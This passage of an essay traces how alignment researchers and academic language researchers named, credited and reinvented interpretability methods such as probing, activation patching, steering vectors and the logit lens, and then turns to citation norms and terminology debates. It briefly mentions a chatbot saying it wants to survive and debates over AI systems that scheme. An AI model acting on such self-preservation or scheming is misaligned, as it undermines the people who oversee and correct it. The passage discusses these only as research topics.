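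In their 2022 work on ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related procedure they called causal tracing. They added noise to the name "Space Needle" until the model no longer placed it in Seattle, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back.

Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed activation patching to the ROME paper, yet classified the technique as mechanistic and the paper as not. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead trace the technique to Vig and Geiger. Belinkov co-wrote both Vig's paper and the ROME paper, so the new mechanistic interpretability community got its standard causal tool from the same community it was setting itself apart from. "Activation patching" was at least the fourth name for the technique, and academics had introduced the other three.

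### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research posted a method called causal scrubbing on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. It uses patching to test whether an explanation of a network is right. One commenter on Casper's post thought it was closely related to work on causal abstraction by Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. He suspected that safety researchers weren't engaging deeply with that work, though he said he hadn't looked too closely.

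In 2021, Geiger's group applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In their version, the explanation of a network is a simple program whose variables correspond to parts of the network. The explanation is good if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

The two methods are similar but can give different results. For example, someone might claim that in a network that adds three numbers, neuron P holds the sum of the first two and neuron Q holds the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6.

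An interchange intervention gives P its value from a different input, such as (4, 5, 6). If the claim is right, P now holds 9 and the output should change to 9 + 3 = 12. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the output at 6. It could take P's value from (0, 3, 8), where the first two numbers also add up to 3, and Q's from (7, 7, 3). It also gives every neuron the explanation leaves out its value from a random input.

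Suppose neuron R also holds the sum of the first two numbers, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Someone claims, wrongly, that the network averages P and R before adding the third number. Scrubbing replaces R's value only with values from inputs that have the same sum, so the output stays at 6 and the false claim passes. An interchange intervention can set R to 9 while P stays at 3. If the claim were true, the average would be 6 and the output would be 6 + 3 = 9, but the network still gives 6, so the claim fails. Scrubbing is stricter about omissions, because an interchange intervention doesn't intervene on the rest of the network.

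Causal scrubbing uses the same operation as causal abstraction but is a different test, so it would be wrong to call it a renamed version. Geiger's group later described it, along with many other methods, in terms of causal abstraction.

Casper thought causal scrubbing was exciting, but he criticized producing explanations for it by searching for parts of the network that could be scrubbed away without harm. He considered this a form of network compression. Researchers had shown in 2020 that deleting connections from a network with random weights can leave a smaller network that performs a task, so a subnetwork that works in isolation may reveal little about how the full network does the job.

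### Steering vectors

Steering relies on the idea that differences between activation vectors have meaning, which word embeddings had made famous by 2013. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen". At the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to alter a model's activations as it processed text. This adjusted how the model represented singular and plural, and improved its choice of singular or plural verbs.

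Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters introduced the term "steering vectors" for language models in 2022. They used gradient descent to find a vector that, when added to an unmodified model's activations, made the model produce a given sentence. They could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative sentences.

Alex Turner and colleagues, who developed their approach in a series of forum posts in 2023, found a cheaper way to get a vector. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

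v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the activation vector on a new prompt and α sets the strength of the effect. If the two prompts give (3, 1) and (−1, 2), then v is (4, −1), and with α at 0.5 an activation vector of (1, 1) becomes (3, 0.5). The method needs no training. Turner's group called this approach activation engineering. In the abstract of their August 2023 paper, they cited Subramani's group, which had learned steering vectors by optimization. They borrowed the term "steering vectors" from that earlier work and stated what they had changed.

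### What Zou and colleagues credited

Zou and colleagues published "Representation Engineering" two months after Turner's paper, and divided the subject into reading representations and controlling them. To read a concept, they gave a model many texts, asked it how much of the concept each contained, and recorded its activations. They then fitted a linear model to the activations, typically by finding the main direction in which pairs of them differed. Burns and colleagues had already tried a very similar procedure as a simpler alternative to their own method, and it was 70.1 percent accurate.

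Zou and colleagues added or subtracted such directions to control a model. In one experiment, a model completed well-known quotations word for word 89.3 percent of the time. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with memorized quotations, this fell to 47.6 percent. The same change lowered accuracy on a separate test of the dates of historical events only from 97.2 to 96.2 percent, so the model hadn't simply lost its knowledge.

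The first version of "Representation Engineering" already cites four of Turner's forum posts on steering and the paper that followed, so Zou's team didn't add the credit in response to complaints. The credit is a single sentence saying that Turner's method used differences between individual examples. If critics did suspect Zou's team of taking steering from Turner, the dispute would be between two groups of alignment researchers, and several of Zou's co-authors worked at the Center for AI Safety.

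The name "representation engineering" may have reduced the recognition Turner received afterwards. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites only Zou's paper where it introduces the manipulation of concepts inside a model, though this is just one passage in one review.

Language researchers have a stronger complaint, and Belinkov's criticism was accurate. The related-work section of "Representation Engineering" covers saliency maps, circuits and edits to factual knowledge. It cites Burns and another study that trained classifiers on activations, but it doesn't discuss probing as a field or mention Subramani's steering vectors. The references omit Alain and Bengio, Elazar's tests and Belinkov's 2022 review of probing.

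Zou and colleagues also overstated how new their perspective was. They took it from a school of neuroscience that studies patterns of activity across populations of neurons, and wrote that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But a probe trained on a whole layer reads such a pattern, and language researchers had already been using these probes for seven years.

Alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar point in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*. He wrote that training a linear classifier was an "extremely well known technique" and seemed to read representations as well as Zou's method in the one comparison he found. He cautioned that a single experiment shouldn't count for much, and that the classifier might need more examples.

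Later surveys kept the label but classified probing differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* groups probes with contrast-consistent search and representation engineering as "concept-based interpretability", separate from mechanistic interpretability. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) lists probing among the approaches that differ from representation engineering. The first grouping better reflects how the methods work.

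### Olah's and Nanda's explanations

Chris Olah said in 2024 that he had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Just before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted to persuade such skeptics to reconsider by using a different term.

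This is a good answer to the suspicion that he was relabeling language researchers' work, since he was addressing people who knew interpretability from computer vision. But it doesn't justify the contrast with "non-mechanistic" research after his successors moved into language, where saliency had never been the main approach. The distinction from saliency has also become less clear, because Nanda and others now speed up patching by estimating its effects from gradients, which many saliency maps also use.

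In a 2022 guide, Nanda avoided strictly defining mechanistic interpretability but said it "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and attitude to evidence. That probably explains why people identified with the community. It also implies that the methods alone didn't set the field apart, which is close to Andreas's point.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech reported in 2024 that when he asked people about to start doctorates which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly said mechanistic interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Many language researchers also adopted the label, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest they did so partly for the students and funding.

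### Collaboration and continued separation

Members of the two communities were working together by the time Saphra and Wiegreffe described the divide. Chan, who had helped develop causal scrubbing, and Geiger, who had helped develop causal abstraction, helped organize the 2024 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability with Nanda. Geiger and Nanda also co-wrote a paper warning that patching can make a direction look important when the model doesn't normally use it. Geiger then co-wrote a reply with a different group, which disputed whether "illusion" was the right word for this.

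In 2025 BlackboxNLP ran a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Belinkov, Geiger and Wiegreffe helped create. By then the term "mechanistic interpretability" no longer identified a rival community.

Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that the newcomers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but still mostly did not submit to the specialized language venues. More recently, alignment researchers have also disagreed among themselves about mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of work had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. Hendrycks was the senior author of "Representation Engineering". A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an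 "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

### Reinvention or missing citations?

Contrast-consistent search is a probe with a new loss, and activation patching is the technique that Vig and Geiger published in 2020. The case is less clear for steering vectors, because Turner and Subramani changed activations in the same way but obtained their vectors differently. Academics published all three tools first, about six years earlier for probes but only about one year earlier for steering vectors.

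Turner cited the closest precedent, and Zou cited Turner. Burns and Zou both neglected the literature on probing, and Nanda's guide credited patching to a paper published two years after the technique appeared. These omissions mattered in practice because language researchers had already worked out controls for probes that succeed for the wrong reasons, and anyone who learned about probing only from Burns's or Zou's paper would not have known to look for them.

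The alignment researchers added something in each case. Burns and colleagues showed how to train a probe on unlabeled questions, Turner's group showed how to steer a model with two prompts and no training, and Chan's group devised a test that penalizes explanations for what they leave out. The charge of failing to cite earlier work is better supported for probing than for any other idea considered so far. The charge of pure renaming fits only activation patching, which academics had already renamed twice.

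## Forum ideas in academic papers and the question of credit

Language researchers could point to specific papers on probing and patching that alignment researchers had overlooked. People who counter that academics take ideas from the alignment forums without credit have been much less specific.

### Who has made the counter-charge

The counter-charge appears most plainly in a comment on *Publish or Perish* (2023), a LessWrong post in which the AI professor David Krueger urged alignment researchers to make their work readable to academics. Krueger suggested, cynically by his own account, that leaving work unpublished creates a "moat", since anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to the people already there. The commenter replied that the incentives favor publishing, and warned authors who post only on LessWrong about "having your ideas stolen", but gave no example. The commenter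 also expected such authors to get fewer citations and less recognition.

A better-documented grievance concerns step-by-step reasoning. In July 2020, early users of GPT-3, some of them playing the text game AI Dungeon, found that writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps let the model solve arithmetic problems it usually failed. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely. Researchers later published similar methods as "scratchpads" (2021) and "chain-of-thought prompting" (2022), and some people who remember the original discovery describe these papers as rediscoveries. Their claim is about who came first and doesn't imply that anyone copied. Because the discovery came from users of a game and a commercial service, it is only loosely connected to alignment research.

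Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped devise cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, made a different complaint about LessWrong. In this framework, a machine is uncertain about what a person wants and learns it by interacting with them. *Arguing about LessWrong's Engagement* reproduces his long dispute on Twitter with Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Hadfield-Menell said that forum members had mistaken a language for analyzing alignment problems for a proposed solution, and had rejected it almost without thought. Habryka answered that LessWrong had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments about the framework, and that Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, Stuart Russell, had presented it as a solution. The two men disagreed about whether forum members had understood the work, not about whether they had named its source.

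No named researcher seems to have publicly accused a particular academic paper of taking an idea from the alignment forums without credit, even in 2025 and 2026. Several academic groups credited their sources, including von Oswald's for "mesa-optimizer" and Zou's for Turner's steering posts. Forum members themselves took "goal misgeneralization" to academic venues. The counter-charge that academics take forum ideas without credit can therefore be judged only by comparing pairs of works that overlap.

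### Telling borrowing from rediscovery

When a paper resembles an earlier forum post, its authors may have borrowed from the post, reached the idea independently, or drawn on an older source that the post's author also knew. Publication dates can show that the post didn't borrow from the paper, but not which of these explanations is correct.

The best evidence of borrowing is a documented route of contact, such as a shared author, an acknowledgment, or a link in an earlier draft. Distinctive wording and examples are the next best evidence. Suppose any team that borrowed from a post would repeat its general claim, and half of all independent teams familiar with the same older literature would make it anyway. Finding the claim in a later paper then only doubles the odds that the team borrowed from the post. If any borrower would also repeat an unusual example from the post, and only one independent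 team in a hundred would think of it, finding the example multiplies the odds by 100.

A common source makes the overlap weaker evidence of borrowing, because the two authors are more likely to have reached the idea independently. The lack of a common source doesn't prove borrowing, but it leaves fewer other explanations.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who publishes mainly on LessWrong, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, the forum's reference page on the topic, takes its definition from his 2021 post about testing the idea. Wentworth claims that, for most systems, the information relevant far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself. He identifies these low-dimensional summaries with the objects and concepts people use, and expects many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, to learn roughly the same ones.

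For example, a planet contains an enormous number of rocks, but the path of a distant spacecraft depends almost entirely on the planet's mass and the position of its center, which four numbers can describe. Anyone who needs to predict such paths has a reason to use those numbers, whatever kind of brain or computer they have.

Wentworth's interest in the question came from alignment. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post written under Evan Hubinger's mentorship, explains that a very strong version of the hypothesis might give "alignment by default". In that case, a system that learned from unlabeled data would form a simple internal representation of what people value, and designers could then direct the system toward it. If the hypothesis is false, a system might sort the world into categories that people can't recognize, which would make it much harder for them to tell the system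 what they want.

The idea was available outside the forum by May 2022, when Wentworth discussed it in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. But it remained mostly theoretical, and in 2023 forum critics complained that there had been no major empirical tests almost two years after he announced the project. Wentworth agreed that he had overstated one of his theoretical claims by assuming that a system governed by fixed constraints would usually have a low-dimensional summary.

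### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT made a similar claim about neural networks three years after Wentworth's post. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), they argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a large enough network recovers the structure of the world that produced them.

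They tested this by comparing which inputs each network treats as similar. For every input, they found the k inputs whose activation vectors were closest to its own, first in network f and then in network g. The alignment score for that input is

m = (number of neighbors in common) / k,

and the score for the two networks is the average over all inputs. With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that the networks agree, on average, on three of the ten nearest neighbors. The measure works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons, because it never compares their activations directly.

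Huh and colleagues compared the representations of 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 percent of the best performance among the 78. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from each other and from the strong ones.

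The researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is well above chance, since two networks with random neighbors would share an average of about 0.1 neighbors out of ten, for a score of about 0.01. But the researchers compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score, which raises the result. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

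The trend also depended on the measure, and was very weak under a stricter one that compares the similarity of every pair of inputs instead of just the nearest neighbors. The researchers defended their choice by arguing that it may not matter how similarly each network represents an orange and Bill Gates. In another test, longer and more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, as one would expect if captions usually leave out much of what is in a picture.

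According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that part of the reported alignment may reflect chance correlations, which become more common as networks grow. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the measured convergence but argues that the mathematics concerns only relations between data points and doesn't support the appeal to Plato.

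### Did one idea come from the other?

Both hypotheses hold that the structure of the world leads different learners to similar representations. They explain this in different ways, however.

Huh and colleagues consider a learner that has to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. They show that, under certain assumptions, its best representation gives observations a and b a similarity of

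log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

plus a constant. If a makes up 10 percent of all observations but 40 percent of those near b, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39. If each event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, then pictures and captions have the same statistics. A vision model and a language model would therefore learn the same similarities.

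This proof requires every observation to preserve all the information about the event behind it, whereas Wentworth's hypothesis is about what remains after most of the information has been lost.

| | Natural abstractions | Platonic representation |
|---|---|---|
| What learners share | low-dimensional summaries | similarities between data points |
| Why they share it | little else matters at a distance | the same events produce all their data |
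| Role of lost information | central | breaks the proof |
| Relation to human concepts | largely the same ones | not required |
| Main evidence when introduced | theory and everyday examples | comparisons of trained networks |
| Main motive | alignment | explaining representation learning |

The two ideas also have precedents in academic research. In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues trained several image classifiers from different random starting weights and matched their neurons. They found that some features appeared reliably in every network while others did not, and called the phenomenon convergent learning. The same year, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi described model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. If the combination works well, the two networks represent images in compatible ways. *Platonic Representation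 Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces the hypothesis to this research and says that Huh's group formalized the earlier observations.

Huh and colleagues don't claim that convergence was their idea. They discuss Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments and the "Anna Karenina scenario", a 2021 proposal by Yamini Bansal and colleagues that all successful networks represent the world alike, as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel. They also mention philosophers of science who think that successive theories converge on the truth. But their references omit Wentworth and every other forum author, as well as Li's paper and the 2020 article in which Olah's group argued that similar features form in different networks.

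Huh's group does not cite Li, whose paper appeared in an academic venue and addressed almost exactly the same question. If they missed her paper or didn't think they needed it, they could easily have passed over a forum post for the same reason. Independent rediscovery is the more likely explanation, because Wentworth and Huh's group had no documented contact, his characteristic argument about distance does not appear in their paper, and both ideas had published predecessors.

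Nobody seems to have accused Huh's group of taking the idea, either. The LessWrong post *An Ontology of Representations* criticizes Wentworth's, Olah's and Huh's hypotheses together as unjustifiably optimistic. Still, a sentence about Wentworth would have improved Huh's paper. The conference proceedings label it a position paper, which argues a case rather than reporting a result, and Wentworth had already argued a closely related case in public.

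### The logit lens

In August 2020 nostalgebraist posted the logit lens on LessWrong. A language model ends by comparing its final activation vector with one direction for each item in its vocabulary, then converting the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. The logit lens does this with the vector from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the activation vector after the chosen layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and W holds the vocabulary directions. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

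Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is", its vocabulary has three words, and the rescaling changes nothing. The direction for "Paris" is (2, 0), for "Rome" (0, 2) and for "the" (1, 1). After a middle layer, h is (0.5, 1), so the scores are 1 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 1.5 for "the", and "Rome" leads with a probability of about 51 percent. After the last layer, h is (2, 0.5), so the scores are 4, 1 and 2.5, and "Paris" leads with about 79 percent. The lens shows that the later layers changed the model's top prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

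In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the early layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, and later guesses gradually approached the final answer. The intermediate predictions almost never resembled the input word, although the model starts from a vector for that word.

Academics had already built networks that could answer from an intermediate layer. In 2020 Maha Elbayad and colleagues published a translation model trained to make predictions at several depths, so that it could stop early on easy words and save computation. The new part of nostalgebraist's method was reading such predictions from a model that nobody had trained to produce them.

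Later researchers kept the name and credited its author. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the "tuned lens" as a refinement of nostalgebraist's technique, which works badly on some models. Their version adds a small trained correction at each layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize alignment researchers for ignoring academic work, cite nostalgebraist's post alongside two academic papers. They also report criticism that the method gives a largely incomplete causal explanation, a point they also make about earlier probes.

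The logit lens shows that academics will sometimes credit a forum post, even one by a pseudonymous author. Unlike Wentworth's hypothesis, it was a technique that anyone could apply in a few lines of code, and researchers who used it needed a name for what they had done. A general argument like Wentworth's is easier to absorb without remembering where it came from.

### Simulators and role play

In September 2022 an author using the name janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong. Alignment researchers had often sorted possible AI systems into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and tools that carry out instructions. Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is better described as a simulator than as any of these, and called the characters in its text simulacra. The simulator governs a character roughly as the laws of physics govern an object. A character can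 have goals even if the model that produces it has none.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar argument in "Role Play with Large Language Models", which appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in *Nature* that November. They proposed thinking of a chatbot as an actor playing a part. A chatbot that says it wants to survive may be playing a character who would say so, as many characters in its training data do.

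They also described a more elaborate picture, in which the model maintains many possible characters at once. Their example is the game of twenty questions, where a human player thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A language model can answer every question consistently without having chosen an object. If the user goes back and asks it to reveal the answer again, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

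The role-play paper openly cites "Simulators" for this picture. The resemblance is strong and includes the essay's unusual vocabulary of simulators and simulacra, so borrowing would seem very likely from the wording alone. McDonell and Reynolds had also published their own paper in 2021 describing a language model's possible continuations as a branching multiverse, an image the role-play paper also uses. The ideas had passed between informal and academic writing for some time before *Nature* published them.

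Work that grew out of the essay has drawn the opposite complaint. "Semiotic physics", a series of forum discussions, applied the mathematics of changing systems to the text that language models produce. An outside reader who commented on Krueger's post found the subject extremely important but objected that the participants wrote as though nobody had thought of it before.

### Why forum posts go uncited

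Many academics never see the posts. In 2023 a LessWrong user reported that one could attend a whole machine learning conference without finding any sign that the site existed. Researchers can't read every blog, so they use publication in a reviewed venue as a first filter. They also search indexes that have covered the forums poorly. *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* announced a partial exception for the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, and readers then tried to work out how to find LessWrong posts on Google Scholar.

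The forums' own habits make this worse. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* notes that academic publications must have related work sections but forum posts generally don't. Researchers often find new work by checking who has cited a paper they know, and a post that cites nothing won't appear in that search. According to the essay, though, demanding these sections probably wouldn't do much to make forum authors learn the literature, compared with teaching them research skills or writing reviews for them.

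Posting a preprint would help, but authors disagree about how easy this is. One commenter on *Publish or Perish* said that moderators of the preprint server arXiv had made clear they didn't want forum posts. Another replied that some posts already looked like papers and that arXiv had accepted work clearly from the alignment community. A third had turned two forum projects into preprints and thought the effort worthwhile, although both needed substantial rewriting and expansion.

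Academics' distrust of alignment research is another obstacle to crediting forum posts. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Krueger said that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". An author who expects this reaction from reviewers has a reason to omit a forum post that influenced the work, or to cite a more respectable source for the same idea. Evidence that authors have done this is lacking, and it would be hard to detect from a reference list.

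Hadfield-Menell thought bad experiences also keep academics away from the forums. He described an economist who wrote a theoretical paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. By his account, commenters attacked the paper's assumptions without engaging with their implications, and the economist asked him what the point of taking part was. Habryka doubted the story because Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the post. Researchers who stay away won't know which forum ideas they ought to cite.

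### What authors owe a forum post

None of these reasons excuses authors who read a post and used it without credit. A zoologist writing for Scientific American, in *The pain of not getting cited*, accepts that nobody needs to cite all 171 papers on how certain snakes eat when three good reviews exist, but says authors should credit whoever supplied the key data or argument that inspired their work. He also thinks it right to cite an earlier study that reached the same conclusion. Both duties apply wherever the earlier work appeared. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, add that citations let readers place a claim among existing research and examine it. In their view, an author who cites famous figures and overlooks the original source credits the wrong person and shows a poor grasp of the subject.

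Authors can't cite work they haven't found, and searching takes time. In a discussion called *What are some ideas that LessWrong has reinvented?*, Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment and neuroscience, objected to the assumption that reinvention shows something has gone wrong, because understanding earlier work takes time that could be spent on something else. He was defending forum authors, but the argument applies equally well to academics who haven't read the forums. It is less persuasive for either group once someone has pointed out the earlier work, because adding a reference then takes minutes.

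Conference rules make a similar distinction. Under ACL's citation policy, authors should cite relevant research that they know of and consider sound, even if it hasn't been peer reviewed, and especially if it influenced their work. They should also know the refereed literature, but may be excused for missing unpublished work. ICLR's 2025 reviewer guide likewise encouraged authors to discuss all relevant papers, but acknowledged that they might not know of those outside peer-reviewed proceedings and journals. Neither text singles out blog or forum posts. ICLR has also run a track for peer-reviewed blog posts since 2022, so at least one major conference doesn't consider the format itself disqualifying.

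Machine learning papers routinely cite informal sources when their authors have used software or a model. Huh and colleagues' references include a company blog post announcing Llama 3 and two code repositories. Conventions for citing web pages therefore already exist, and a forum post that supplied an argument can be cited the same way. Under ACL's policy, Huh's group could be excused for not knowing about Wentworth's hypothesis, but Shanahan's group had to cite "Simulators" because it knew the post and drew on it.

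## Whether separate names and venues help or harm research

Alignment researchers disagree about whether having their own vocabulary and venues helps or harms their work. Some think isolation has made their colleagues repeat old work, while others think the field gave up good ideas to please researchers in neighboring fields. Citation rules can settle who deserves credit for an idea, but they can't resolve this disagreement.

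### Casper's case against isolation

Stephen Casper made the most general version of the complaint in a series of forum posts in 2023. He described interpretability researchers in AI safety as a small community, held together by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. He had often heard them tell junior researchers to start projects and not spend much time reading. He agreed that nothing replaces project experience, but thought this advice led to blind spots. Some also spoke, a little pejoratively, of "traditional interpretability".

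Casper gave a rough indication of how much alignment researchers might be missing. Of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability methods he co-wrote in 2022, only one was about circuits, their most popular approach, and they had done a significant part of the work in only four. Casper and his co-authors chose the categories, so the count is only suggestive.

Besides repeated work, Casper was concerned that people who read the same things tend to make the same bets, and may all miss the same opportunity. His example was intrinsic interpretability, which means training a network to be easier to understand instead of only examining it afterwards. The two approaches usually combine well, but safety researchers had done little work on intrinsic interpretability. He guessed that this was partly because of the interests of the community's founders.

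In his AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, he described a finding from research on adversarial examples that people seldom discuss as interpretability. In 2019, researchers subtly altered images so that a network would mistake, say, a cat for a dog, and then labeled the altered cat "dog". Most of the images looked mislabeled to people, but a new network trained on them could classify ordinary images reasonably well. Networks evidently use patterns that people can't readily see, which matters to anyone who interprets features by looking at examples.

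Readers reported similar problems in other areas. One saw them in value learning, where researchers try to infer what people want from how they behave. Another said that forum authors' knowledge of causality had stopped at Judea Pearl's textbook. A commenter in that discussion brought up finite factored sets, a mathematical framework from the forums, but conceded when questioned that academics had not already produced it. He claimed that hundreds of academics were studying the same question, how to reason about causes when nobody has defined the variables in advance. He thought someone who ignores that work is unlikely to come up with anything new. This is a reasonable argument about probability, but it can't show that a particular idea is unoriginal.

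### The comparison with program synthesis

Casper's boldest example was program synthesis, the study of how to make computers write programs that meet a specification. He divided mechanistic interpretability into guessing what algorithm a network runs and testing the guess. Since the guess is in effect a program, working it out from the network's inputs and outputs resembles program synthesis, while working it out from the network's internal structure resembles translating between programming languages.

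Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 6. It turns 2 and 3 into 5, and 3 and 3 into 6. It might be adding them, adding them modulo 7, or adding them and stopping at 6. Trying 5 and 4 would distinguish these guesses, since the answers would be 9, 2 and 6 respectively. But the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. With ten possible instructions at each step, there are 100,000 programs of five steps and 10²⁰ of twenty.

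Program synthesis textbooks cover this difficulty, and Casper noted that the field's methods failed on large problems. He concluded that mechanistic interpretability had succeeded only where the program was simple enough for a person to write by hand. To go further, researchers would need to generate explanations automatically, and he pointed to existing work on converting networks into decision trees or short programs. He admitted that this work hadn't scaled well either. A few months later he told Filan that coding models and chatbots had made many such processes easier to automate.

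One commenter thought a connection between interpretability and program synthesis was possible but far from obvious. He wrote that interpretability researchers should perhaps pay more attention to program synthesis, but that calling their work "reinventing" was "far too strong". He added that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that work on real ones. Casper didn't dispute this in general, but he had seen no clear trend toward competitive tools in six years of research on circuits. Another commenter found two forum posts from 2022 that had already drawn the comparison. Casper replied that the posts offered an analogy but no method.

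The commenter who objected to "reinventing" was right. Someone who wants a program that sorts a list can usually accept any program that sorts correctly, but an interpretability researcher wants the program the network actually runs, so a different program with the same outputs would be wrong. The two fields share a hard step, which makes the comparison a useful warning about difficulty, but it doesn't show that one field repeated the other's results.

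### The defense of reinvention

Another reader said he voted against Casper's post because reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable and Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but said it had not been in the cases he discussed, such as superposition and entanglement. He asked for the best argument for isolation and renaming.

The fullest answer came from the commenter who had distinguished ordinary variety in terminology from a group's isolation from its field. He argued that the literature is too large and messy for anyone to engage with all of it. He added that reference lists show little about how ideas traveled, because much of the communication is private and a paper doesn't record how its authors were thinking. He considered reinvention, and even starting from scratch, valuable parts of scholarship that help a field progress.

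How much a newcomer should read depends partly on how often reading helps. Suppose a week of reading has a 10 percent chance of turning up a paper that saves three months of work. The expected saving is about 1.3 weeks, so the search is barely worthwhile. With a 5 percent chance, it isn't. The chance was much higher for probing, where language researchers had already published the necessary controls. It is lower for a question that few people have asked, although a newcomer can't always tell whether hers is one of those.

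### Turner's warning about suggestive names

In 2024, Alex Turner, whose group developed activation engineering, worried less about whether alignment's terms were new than whether they misled people. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, a later version of his essay, he quotes an old artificial intelligence memo about programmers who call a program's main loop "understand". The memo recommends calling it "G0034" instead and then seeing whether anyone believes G0034 understands anything.

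Turner's main example is "reward", which sounds like something a system wants. In a simple kind of reinforcement learning, each action changes a weight θ by

η × R × (d log p / dθ),

where R is the reward, p is the probability the agent had given to the action it took, and η is the learning rate. Suppose an agent pulls the left of two levers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the probability is 50 percent. For this formula, d log p / dθ is 1 − p. If the agent pulls the left lever, R is 1 and η is 1, then θ rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 62 percent.

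In this calculation, R only sets the size of the change, and nothing in the agent represents it. Calling R the "update multiplier" wouldn't change the arithmetic, but fewer people would assume that the agent wants more of it. Turner thinks trained systems probably won't pursue reward for its own sake. Some might, particularly if they receive rewards as inputs, but that conclusion needs support beyond the name "reward".

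He objects to "agent", "optimal" and "mesa objective" on similar grounds, and warns about "learning" and "hallucination" in ordinary machine learning. Loose terms can also keep people away from relevant research. He complains of amateur debates about whether AI systems that scheme would be "simpler" than honest ones, sometimes by people unaware of work on inductive bias, the study of which solutions training favors.

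In the 2024 version, Turner also claimed that much of the case for accidents caused by AI came down to "subtle word games". Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the terms could mislead but rejected this further claim. He said that replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" would not weaken one argument they discussed. Turner thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals.

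Other commenters disliked Turner's remedy. One used "expectation" to mean a weighted average and didn't want to prove it every time, so he preferred to criticize bad arguments instead of changing the words. Others found that long substitutes used up working memory, and one suggested asking for a concrete example whenever someone says "optimizer". Another feared that technical replacements would hide how little anyone understands about agency. Turner had some support from a reader with the username "mesaoptimizer", who no longer endorsed that term or the concept.

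One commenter said that the suggestive names came from mainstream AI, and that LessWrong's failure was to accept them uncritically. "Reward", "agent" and "optimal" did come from mainstream AI, though "mesa objective" did not. Turner's argument therefore gives alignment researchers no general reason to prefer established terms to their own. In 2026, for instance, Gurnee and colleagues adopted "global workspace" from cognitive science instead of coining a term. Borrowing the name makes the older theory easier to find, but that theory is about consciousness, and readers may assume its other claims apply too.

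### Ngo's case for keeping a distance

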